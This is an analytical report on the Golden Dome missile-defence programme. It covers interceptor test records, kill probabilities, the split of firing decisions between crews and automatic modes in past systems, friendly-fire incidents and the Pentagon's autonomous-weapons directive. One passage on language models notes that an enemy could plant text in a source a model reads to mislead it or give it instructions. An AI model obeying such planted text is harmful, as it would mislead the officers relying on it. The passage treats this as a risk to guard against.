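The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) reports 12 intercepts in 19 attempts, but its table shows 11 successful tests and eight failures. The difference probably comes from a 2019 test in which the agency fired two interceptors at one target. The first destroyed the warhead and the second hit another object, so the agency seems to have counted two intercepts but one attempt. The agency's *FTG-12 (Flight Test Ground-Based Midcourse Defense-12)* (2023) reports another success, against an intermediate-range missile, which is slower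 than an ICBM. That brings the total to 12 successful tests out of 20, or 60 per cent.

Critics have disputed some of the successes. *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014), by a physicist who later co-chaired the American Physical Society's study, counted eight successes in the first 17 tests where the Pentagon counted nine. A single disputed test matters in such a short record. With 12 successes in 20 tests, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 36 to 81 per cent, and that assumes the tests were a fair sample of real attacks. Several early tests used prototypes, so the record may understate how well the present interceptors work, though it may also overstate it because the tests were planned and the targets were known.

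If each shot has a 56 per cent chance of hitting and the shots are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.44⁴, or just under 4 per cent, so at least one would hit about 96 per cent of the time.

That calculation assumes the crew is firing at the right object. Suppose the software picks a decoy 20 per cent of the time, and all four interceptors are fired at the object it picks. The chance of success is then 0.8 × 96 per cent, or about 77 per cent. Firing more interceptors can bring it closer to 80 per cent but never above, because in a fifth of cases they are all aimed at a decoy.

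| Shots fired | Always the right object | Each shot has its own 20% chance of a wrong choice | All shots share one 20% chance of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 81% | 70% | 65% |
| 4 | 96% | 91% | 77% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 99% | 79.9% |

The last two columns differ only in whether targeting errors are independent for each shot or shared by all of them. A trade article, Military Embedded Systems' *Golden Dome* (2025), includes correct target selection among the probabilities that determine whether a single shot succeeds. It is dangerous to treat that probability as independent for each interceptor, as the third column does. If every interceptor relies on the same classifier, the fourth column is closer to the truth. Each kill vehicle's own sensor might correct some of the errors, but identical kill vehicles could all select the same decoy.

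This gives a rough measure of how much improvements in AI could help. Going from four shots to eight raises the chance of success in the last column by three percentage points. Keeping four shots but cutting the rate of wrong choices from 20 to 10 per cent raises it by almost ten points, to 87 per cent.

AI would not have prevented most of the eight failures in the test record. In two, the interceptor never left its silo. In three, the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster, and in another the cooling for its infrared sensor broke down. Only the two failures in 2010, which the agency attributes to sensor performance and to guidance, resemble problems that better sensing or steering software might have solved. The three separation failures also show that the shots may not be independent even when discrimination is perfect, because every interceptor in a salvo can have the same faulty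 part.

### Golden Dome's command system

Golden Dome is supposed to combine these tasks in a single command system. In January 2026 its director, Guetlein, made building a basic version of that system and connecting interceptors to it top priorities for the next two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A consortium of nine companies is guiding the system's development.

On September 14, 2026, Guetlein said that in peacetime the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop", and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". He could mean a change over several days as a crisis grows, which would give officials time to approve each step, or a change during a single attack as the number of missiles rises. In the second case, the software might reduce the human role based on its own count of the missiles, so an error in the count could remove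 the people who might have noticed it.

Gopalaswamy and Dant, who reported the remarks, compare this plan to a slider and ask who would move it and what would happen if an enemy learned what moves it. Both support Golden Dome and write from inside the industry, but they argue that the government has bought sensors and interceptors without the rules that connect them or a way to test those rules. This may be overstated, since Guetlein said in December 2025 that companies were already working on the fire-control software, according to the transcript in the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland* (2025). The Pentagon has not published the system's design, so outsiders can't tell whether that software includes rules for when to reduce the human role.

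At the same event, Kathy Warden, head of the contractor Northrop Grumman, said that fire control needed different governance from flying an uncrewed aircraft. Other officials put more emphasis on speed. A NORAD general wants an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, while the Defense Innovation Unit accepts a delay a thousand times longer. Milliseconds matter in steering a kill vehicle but much less in deciding to launch one, since the sensors need about 15 seconds of tracking to find a first aim point.

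The software the unit requested would also do little to determine the human role. Peck reports that the alerts should work with an analyst who approves them, with a person who only supervises, or in an automated process. The military could therefore switch among the three without buying anything new.

The public evidence that automation works comes mostly from a test in June 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated a multitude of incoming threats". NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) reproduces his post, which names drones and cruise missiles as targets but does not mention a ballistic missile. He did not say how many targets there were, what decoys accompanied them or whether a person approved each shot.

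The test was probably part of an event at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico that *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* (Keller, 2026) reported the same week. The military fired lasers and microwave weapons there while Hegseth and Emil Michael watched. Such weapons work over short distances, mainly against drones and other targets inside the atmosphere. A typical cruise missile flies at about 250 metres a second, while an ICBM's warhead travels through space at about seven kilometres a second. Success at White Sands is useful evidence that software can link sensors to weapons and choose among several targets, but very little evidence that it can find a nuclear warhead among decoy balloons.

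In August, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's deputy director, made the more modest claim that the programme's first two large tests were designed to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). One took place at White Sands in June. He promised bigger and more complex tests over the next year, if Congress provides the money. According to NDTV Profit, Hegseth has meanwhile moved to limit the Pentagon office that tests weapons independently, which would make future claims of success harder to check.

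The first version of Golden Dome may not need much automation. Guetlein says the stage due in 2028 will focus on defending against an attack by a "rogue nation" or one meant to destroy U.S. leadership, with the full system following by 2035. Defense Daily suggests that the 2028 version could consist largely of the existing ground-based interceptors with some additions. Their crews would have time to approve each shot. The Space Force plans only to demonstrate an initial capability for orbital interceptors in 2028.

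### Where a language model could help

A language model could be most useful before anyone launches a missile. Guetlein told the Senate that the technology for Golden Dome already exists and that the hard part is integrating it. Much of that work is writing software that lets radars, satellites and launchers from different makers exchange data, and language models are good at writing software. They could also write tests, check settings for errors and help analysts review trial results. In December 2004, an interceptor stayed in its silo because of a faulty software configuration, the sort of mistake an automated check might catch.

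A model's unpredictability matters less when it writes software in advance. Engineers can spend months testing a program that Claude has written, and the finished program will follow the same instructions every time it runs. They cannot examine advice as thoroughly if Claude produces it during an attack.

Planners could use a language model to invent attacks that their rules don't cover, or to find contradictions in hundreds of pages of procedures. Intelligence officers could have it summarise reports of unusual activity at a missile base. The model would sometimes leave out an important detail or state something false, but on a quiet day an officer has time to check the original report. An enemy could also plant text in a source the model reads, to mislead it or give it instructions, so the officer would need to know where each claim came from.

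Advice during an attack is more difficult. Suppose an officer types "protect the capital first". A language model could turn this into new values for Vⱼ and pass them to a conventional assignment program. That would be quicker than having the officer edit a table of numbers. But the model might interpret "first" as a somewhat higher value for the capital, or as an order to send no interceptors elsewhere until the capital is safe. If it chose the wrong meaning, the program would calculate the best plan for priorities the officer didn't intend. A menu of a few plans that officials had already approved would be less flexible but probably safer.

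The model could also explain a recommendation in plain words, such as why three interceptors should go to the city and one to the base. This would help a tired crew if the explanation were correct. But language models can give a convincing reason that has little to do with how the other program reached its result, and a crew with a minute to decide would have no time to check it.

A language model writes its answer one word or fragment at a time, so a short reply may take a second or two and a carefully reasoned one much longer. That is too slow for steering and a serious drawback for an interceptor in orbit, but a crew with 14 minutes to fire at a warhead in midcourse would have time to wait. The crew's larger problem would be that the model might answer differently if someone described the same attack in different words. Nobody has a collection of real ICBM attacks on which to measure how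 often this happens.

A fair evaluation would therefore need simulated attacks with decoys that the model's developers had never seen. It would repeat each attack with the facts reworded, and compare the model's errors and speed with those of the conventional program and trained crews. Neither Hegseth nor Gibson mentioned a language model when they described the 2026 tests, and neither gave an error rate for any kind of AI. Crews would also need preparation. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force commanders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

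Claude is therefore an odd choice for the missile in Michael's scenario. The AI he described on All-In had learned automatic target recognition, which is a job for a trained classifier. The Pentagon can get such software elsewhere. Peck mentions two partnerships already working on AI for missile defence, Northrop Grumman with Camgian and BAE with Scale AI. If Anthropic had refused to help with interception, the defenders would have lost useful help with programming and analysis, but they would probably have fired the same interceptors at the same objects.

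Michael was more broadly concerned about a contract that might last many years, and a language model's role could grow in that time. An agent that now prepares reports could later run the tracking and assignment programs and present their results to an officer as a single recommendation. Code that Claude had written years earlier could also influence an interception, even if Claude wasn't running at the time.

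## How do existing missile defences divide the decision between people and machines?

Navies and armies have let short-range weapons fire at incoming missiles automatically since about 1980. People decide in advance what the weapon may attack, and the machine chooses the target and when to fire. The United States is more cautious in its defence against ICBMs, where a crew authorises the launch. People and machines have both shot down the wrong aircraft, often for similar reasons.

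### Four weapons that can fire by themselves

Phalanx is a gun that defends a warship against missiles that have got past its other defences. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a sailor normally controls it and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. The crew chooses the mode beforehand and can block off directions in which the gun must not fire. In automatic mode, the gun's computer looks for objects closing fast on the ship, opens fire, tracks its own bullets by radar and corrects the aim. A sailor can stop it with a hold-fire control but has to act quickly, because the gun reaches only about 1.5 kilometres and a typical cruise missile covers that distance in six seconds.

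The Phalanx gun reacts to how an object moves and does little to identify it. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of chaff, metal strips used as a decoy, against an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several of its bullets hit the Missouri, but no one died.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to missiles that can reach targets well over 100 kilometres away. Officers write "doctrine statements" in advance, which tell the computer how to treat any object with a certain speed, altitude, heading, range and identification signal. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Three of them, including Auto SM despite its name, require a person to act before a missile leaves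 the ship. In the fourth, Auto-Special, Aegis chooses and fires at whatever matches the doctrine statements. The crew can cancel an engagement or turn a key that blocks every launch. An interceptor in orbit would need the same kind of rules, but a ship's captain can rewrite them as the situation changes and can often see the situation for himself.

A small crew in a control van operates Patriot, the Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Before a fight, the crew loads identification codes, enters the areas to defend and selects a semi-automatic or automatic mode. The computer then classifies each track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends a shot and waits for an operator to press a button. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator orders it to hold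 fire. The automatic mode exists mainly for ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile and three to four for another, and the crew sees the missile for only part of that time.

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, saves most of its interceptors by not firing at rockets heading for open ground. Officers mark the areas to protect beforehand, and the computer calculates where each rocket will land. Israeli soldiers have described approving interceptions with a button, but other public accounts say the system has a fully automatic mode. An operator can refuse a shot or take a battery out of automatic operation, but rockets from Gaza can reach the nearest Israeli towns in about 15 seconds, so the operator has little time to think before approving a shot.

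Israel's public alarms need no approval. Gopalaswamy and Dant explain that a radar detection can set them off within seconds because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Some of Iron Dome's mistakes also do little harm. In March 2018 it fired about twenty interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, which the Israeli military blamed on over-sensitive settings. The mistake wasted expensive interceptors, but the military could adjust the settings the next day.

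### Where a crew authorises the launch

In defence against an ICBM, software recommends which ground-based interceptors to fire and when, and an Army crew authorises the launch. The crew can stop an engagement by withholding approval, and can hold back the remaining interceptors after the first has launched.

The crew decides to attack something in a group of objects, and the kill vehicle's software then picks out the warhead by itself, thousands of kilometres from the crew. This gives people more control than a Phalanx does in automatic mode, but less than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

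Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, had a stricter rule for firing and automated more of the battle. It became fully operational in North Dakota in 1975, with about 100 nuclear-armed interceptors. The larger type, Spartan, was designed to explode in space, and the smaller type, Sprint, inside the atmosphere. Because the warheads were nuclear, local crews needed authorization to use them from the president or a commander acting with presidential authority. Public accounts contain little about how far presidents had delegated that authority.

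Safeguard's Sprint interceptors had to meet a warhead in the last seconds of its fall. That left no time to ask for permission, so approval to fire had to come earlier and cover the whole battle. Computers would then assign and guide the interceptors. This design shows that a system can require very senior approval and still leave each shot to a computer. The Army shut Safeguard down in early 1976 after a few months, and it never faced an attack.

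### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on March 23, local time. The fullest public account of its loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Tornado had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew, on watch for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked it with their IFF (identification friend or foe) system, which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

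The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. The British board of inquiry named eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough for a descending jet to meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit didn't display. The battery lacked a second set of identification codes that every coalition aircraft was using. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board says the battery operated "autonomously", meaning it was cut off from other units, not controlled by the computer.

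U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigation blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the crew had acted within existing procedures. Both findings can be true, but the British one is more useful, because a defence has a wider problem if one failed transponder is enough for it to kill a friendly aircrew.

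Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, lists a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, so the pilot evidently mistook the battery's radar for an enemy's.

On April 2 a Patriot unit destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The computer had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study by an Army Research Laboratory specialist in how people work with machines. Scharre writes that an officer then ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to be prepared, but the system was in automatic mode, so the order allowed it to fire.

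People considered the Tornado's track and chose to shoot before its crew was killed, whereas on Scharre's account nobody had quite chosen to fire the shot that killed White. The Defense Science Board found the same weaknesses behind the incidents generally. The encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and air defence units did not have a common picture of the sky. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and crews were trained to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more control.

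Its figures also show how a rare error can become a common one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of fighting, and Patriot shot down two of them, or one in roughly 20,000. That sounds excellent for a machine that watches the sky all day. But there were only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, and so the share of engagements aimed at friendly aircraft was:

2 ÷ (2 + 9) = 18 per cent

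If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, its error rate would have been 0.2 per cent. The same software can be sensible to use in a heavy missile attack but dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying. MIT Technology Review added that flawed intelligence about Iraq's strength had led commanders to deploy too many batteries, which gave the software more chances to make mistakes.

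### When people made the mistake

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which the Iranian military also used. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code. An operator had probably picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport.

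The captain fired about seven minutes after take-off. Investigators concluded that the crew, who were under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously made the data fit that expectation. A doctrine statement that allowed fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the Airbus, since the computer correctly showed it climbing. This doesn't prove that an automatic mode would have been safer in general, since officers expecting an attack would also have written its rules.

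In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after hours of Houthi attacks. Both crew members ejected and survived, and a second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. Navy investigators found that the jets had been mistaken for anti-ship missiles. They faulted the captain's decision to fire, and also cited identification equipment that worked badly and too little training with the rest of the carrier's group. The Patriot reports had already described most of these problems.

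The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has produced more cases. On March 2, local time, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests ground-based missile batteries. The Wall Street Journal then reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had shot down all three. According to Antena 3's account of that report, *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), Kuwaiti forces were on high alert during an Iranian drone attack and declared the jets hostile when the jets appeared on radar.

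A week later, Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) noted that investigators were still examining whether ground systems had played a part. Congressional Research Service data reported in Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (2026) list all three jets as friendly-fire losses. If the Journal was right, a person in a cockpit made the same mistake three times in a row.

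An American F-16 crashed off Oman on December 4, and its pilot survived. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) cites people familiar with the initial review, who said another American fighter had probably shot it down. Iran's armed forces blamed an American F-16, but a semi-official Iranian news agency credited an Iranian missile battery, according to *US F-16 pilot in good condition after fighter downed near Iran* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The official investigation is still open, so it is too early to use this case as evidence.

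### Why a veto may not give control

A supervisor who can stop a machine has formal control over it, but how useful that control is depends on what information the supervisor has that the machine lacks.

Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. He says it leads operators to stop watching closely and to do what the machine recommends when a decision comes. The general who commissioned his research had complained of Patriot crews' "absolute trust in automation".

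Hawley puts little of the blame on the crews. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software misclassified tracks, but the crews' training didn't cover this. The Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, drilled them in routines, and often put inexperienced people in the key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied".

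When the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the crew had a minute to decide whether to fire and almost no independent evidence. The only check available relied on a transponder that had failed, and they had no data link to anyone with a better view. Their training had taught them not to wait, but the inquiry found that if they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

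A made-up example shows why an operator's information matters more than the power to veto. Suppose two operators, both "on the loop" with the same power to veto, each supervise the 11 engagements of 2003. The first cannot tell good classifications from bad and vetoes one engagement in ten at random. On average, this saves 0.2 friendly aircraft but lets 0.9 missiles through, which does more harm than good. The second has a good data link and has often practised with false tracks. This operator catches three-quarters of the mistakes and wrongly vetoes only one in fifty engagements of real missiles, which on average saves 1.5 aircraft and lets 0.18 missiles through.

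The consequences also push an operator towards firing. The MIT slides put the cost of failing to launch at possibly thousands of deaths and the cost of hitting a friendly aircraft at fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, firing minimises the expected deaths whenever the chance that the track is real exceeds:

10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1 per cent

Even an officer who was almost sure the computer was wrong would have a reason to shoot. That reasoning makes sense for a ballistic missile heading for a crowded base, but much less for the Tornado, because an anti-radiation missile mainly threatened the battery itself and, according to the slides, no Patriot crew had ever died in combat. The Army had trained its crews to react the same way to both threats.

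Hawley considers supervision effective only if soldiers, not the automated system, really make the firing decision. He reports that the Defense Science Board asked for training with confusing scenarios and events that crews had not been briefed on. Such training takes longer and costs more than adding a veto button, and an army has to keep paying for it after the memory of the accident fades.

### When people are too slow

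Supporters of automatic modes can point to the attack on the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf in May 1987. An Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the ship, and the crew realised what was coming only seconds before the first one hit. The attack killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and could not fire until someone switched it on, though no one can be sure that it would have stopped either missile.

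Patriot also did its main job in 2003, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth, with no coalition deaths or damage from those missiles. However, the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why the system failed to target several other missiles. The Defense Science Board criticised the automatic protocol but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a design of that kind.

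Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, argues that automatic modes don't remove human judgment. A commander authorises the use of the Phalanx gun to protect the ship, and a sailor decides when the danger justifies switching it to automatic. Horowitz says Phalanx has worked safely this way for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Pentagon policy exempts such purely defensive weapons from an extra review.

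Switching on an automatic mode counts as a decision about its targets only if the person doing it has a good idea of what the weapon will meet while it is on. The case for this is stronger with a gun that can hit only what comes very close and that a crew turns to automatic during an attack. It is weaker with Patriot in 2003, when crews relied on a largely automatic protocol for weeks while thousands of friendly aircraft flew past.

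An automatic mode also cannot help if nothing detects the attack. On March 1, 2026, the day before Kuwait's forces shot down the three friendly F-15Es, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that no radar detected the drone and that the soldiers had received an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. A more sensitive system might have caught it, but would also have raised more false alarms for nervous crews to act on.

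### What carries over to ICBM defence

Crews of ground-based interceptors hardly face the crowded airspace that caused so much trouble in 2003. Their interceptors strike in space, where no airliner or fighter flies, and an object coasting there can't be an aircraft descending to an airfield. The crews also have minutes to decide, compared with one minute for the Patriot crew, so they have time to compare sensors and ask someone else what they see. A person's approval could therefore mean more than it did for the Patriot crew.

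An interceptor in orbit has to strike while a rocket is still climbing, so it must distinguish an attack from the hundreds of harmless rockets that carry satellites into space every year. Patriot faced about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, whereas for the orbital interceptor every large rocket on record would count as friendly.

If a missed warhead would kill 500,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill ten, the earlier formula sets the threshold for firing at a probability of 0.002 per cent, which means almost always firing. The second operator in the example above, who wrongly vetoed one real missile in fifty, would then look reckless. But this result depends on a mistaken shot doing little harm. The harm would be serious if the rocket were carrying astronauts, or if it belonged to a nuclear power that took the interception for an attack, and false nuclear alarms have happened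 before.

ICBM defence differs most from the older systems in its lack of combat experience. Israel could correct Iron Dome's settings because rockets kept coming. The Army learned how far it could trust Patriot's software only after three men had died, though warning signs had appeared in its own tests. The ground-based interceptors have had 20 flight tests but have never been used in combat. Their crews have prepared for a real attack only through drills, and Hawley warns that crews who are good at routines can wrongly believe they are ready for war. Golden Dome's plan to automate more as a threat grows resembles the switch on a Phalanx, but the sailors who use that switch have seen the gun fire at real missiles.

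## Which rules govern a defence that fires without a person's approval?

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot at an incoming missile, but senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before the military develops and uses them. An interceptor in orbit would probably need that review. International law lets a country destroy a missile in flight and keep interceptors in orbit, as long as they carry no nuclear weapons. Commanders must still take precautions to protect bystanders, which is hard when the weapon may have to fire 45 seconds after a launch.

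### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "human in the loop". An officer can exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by deciding when to switch a weapon on and what it may attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting.

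Even officers who work with these weapons have described the rule as stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required "a human within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says he was "simply wrong".

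The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon picks the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator picks an individual target or a "specific target group", and the weapon may do the rest, including tracking, timing the shot and homing in. An autonomous weapon picks its own targets once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon with controls that let a person stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

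The ground-based interceptors seem to be semi-autonomous, because a crew chooses the cluster of objects to attack and the kill vehicle selects a target only from that cluster. The directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and a warhead travelling with its decoys is at least as distinct. This classification is an inference, because DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

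An interceptor in orbit would still be autonomous if officials wrote its orders in advance. Suppose they tell the software to fire at any large rocket that rises from a certain area during a crisis. However carefully written, that order describes a type of target without picking the particular rocket to hit, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon excludes "a general class of targets".

Approval of a whole salvo is harder to classify. If ten missiles are launched together and an officer orders the system to attack those ten, she has arguably selected a specific group. If an eleventh is launched 20 seconds later, her order may not cover it. Just Security describes a similar problem, in which a formation of tanks scatters before a drone swarm arrives, and calls on the Pentagon to explain how narrowly a target group must be defined. A looser definition would let one approval cover an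 entire missile attack without the weapon counting as autonomous.

### The exemption for defence against missiles

An autonomous weapon needs the senior review unless it fits an exemption. The relevant exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that "select and engage materiel targets for local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Materiel is military equipment. A time-critical attack leaves little time to respond, while a saturation attack brings more weapons at once than people can handle one by one. The weapon must also be defending an installation with people in it, or a platform such as a ship with people aboard, and Phalanx meets all of these conditions.

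The Pentagon loosened parts of the exemption when it rewrote the directive in 2023. Its website still has a copy of the older text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with minor changes from 2017, so readers could easily quote the wrong version.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Permitted targets | Anything except humans | "Materiel targets" |
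| Places to defend | "Manned installations" | Installations with personnel, even if the weapon is somewhere else |
| Platforms to defend | Manned ones, with the weapon on board | Those with people aboard, also through a network; deployed drones and uncrewed vessels |
| A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its radio link | Must not choose new targets | No matching sentence in the exemption |
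| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such limit in the waiver clause |

The change about location matters most for missile defence, because a weapon can now qualify for the exemption while far from the base it protects, provided a network connects them. Interceptors in orbit therefore have a stronger case for exemption than they had under the 2012 wording, but they probably still don't qualify.

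Missile interceptors could meet several of the exemption's conditions. An ICBM in its boost phase is about as time-critical as an attack can be, and a large salvo would also be a saturation attack. The missile counts as materiel because it is military equipment with nobody aboard. If an interceptor hit a rocket carrying astronauts by mistake, the target would not have been materiel, but that one error would not remove the exemption, which depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon.

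A defence counts as operator-supervised if it is designed so that a person can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. An interceptor that a person could call off in flight would qualify, but one that nobody could stop after launch would not. The definition does not address whether the operator would know enough to intervene, and a lack of such knowledge was the main problem for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

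"Local defense" is a harder condition to meet. The directive does not define the term, which ordinarily means protecting one place and its surroundings. A fleet of satellites that guards a continent by firing at rockets over Asia is very far from that. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that every missile is heading for a particular place and that the 2023 text no longer requires the weapon to be nearby, but then "local" would exclude almost nothing.

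To be exempt, the shield would also have to defend an installation, such as an air base or a shipyard, and a city like Chicago isn't one. In the boost phase, nobody knows whether the missile will land on a city or on a base, so officers could not limit the interceptors to the exempt cases. Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, gave Business Insider the example of an exempt weapon "protecting a US base from lots of simultaneous missile strikes", which is a much narrower task than Golden Dome's.

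An orbital layer that fires by itself at missiles heading for the United States probably falls outside the exemption, because it is neither local nor limited to defending installations. A ground battery that guards one base with the same software would be exempt. Yet the battery might make more mistakes, because it would work in crowded airspace, so the exemption depends more on a weapon's purpose than on its risk.

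### A review, and how to avoid it

A weapon that does not qualify for the exemption is still allowed if it passes two rounds of approval. When the Pentagon released the 2023 text, Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins. Emil Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he would help decide on the kind of weapon he described to Amodei. For the approval required before the military puts the weapon into use, the under secretary for acquisition takes Michael's place.

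The officials must verify that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders intended, and will otherwise break off or get input from an operator. They must also verify that the design accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and that testers have evidence from realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to fool the weapon. Before anyone uses it, engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unexpected behaviour.

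NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. The directive does lack detailed testing protocols, but the claim is too broad because the 2023 text requires rigorous tests of any AI in a weapon and consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

An interceptor in orbit could be hard to get through several of these checks. It passes over most of the world every day, so its software would have to enforce the geographic limits. Nobody can test it against a real Chinese ICBM with real Chinese decoys. The officials might still approve it, since the directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and explicitly not as avoiding risk by never firing. They would have to decide what level is acceptable when the unintended target might be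 another nuclear power's rocket.

The review may not be due yet, because it is required before formal development, which begins at Milestone B for a large programme and after the preliminary design review for others. The companies working on orbital interceptors received design contracts only in late 2025. The demonstration planned for 2028 would count as a test, which needs no approval for use. But if the Pentagon left a few prototypes switched on afterwards to guard against a real attack, that would count as fielding and require approval.

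The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 text excluded the legal review from this waiver, but the 2023 clause dropped that exclusion. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every autonomous weapon, and the waiver does not cover that paragraph or the requirements for testing and appropriate human judgment. The Pentagon could therefore skip the senior review and still comply with its policy, provided it met these other requirements.

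It is hard to judge how demanding the review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, according to Breaking Defense, but by early 2023 officials would no longer comment on specific weapons. Horowitz called the process "a huge bureaucratic lift", which might lead programme managers to fit their weapons into an exemption. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban, called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks.

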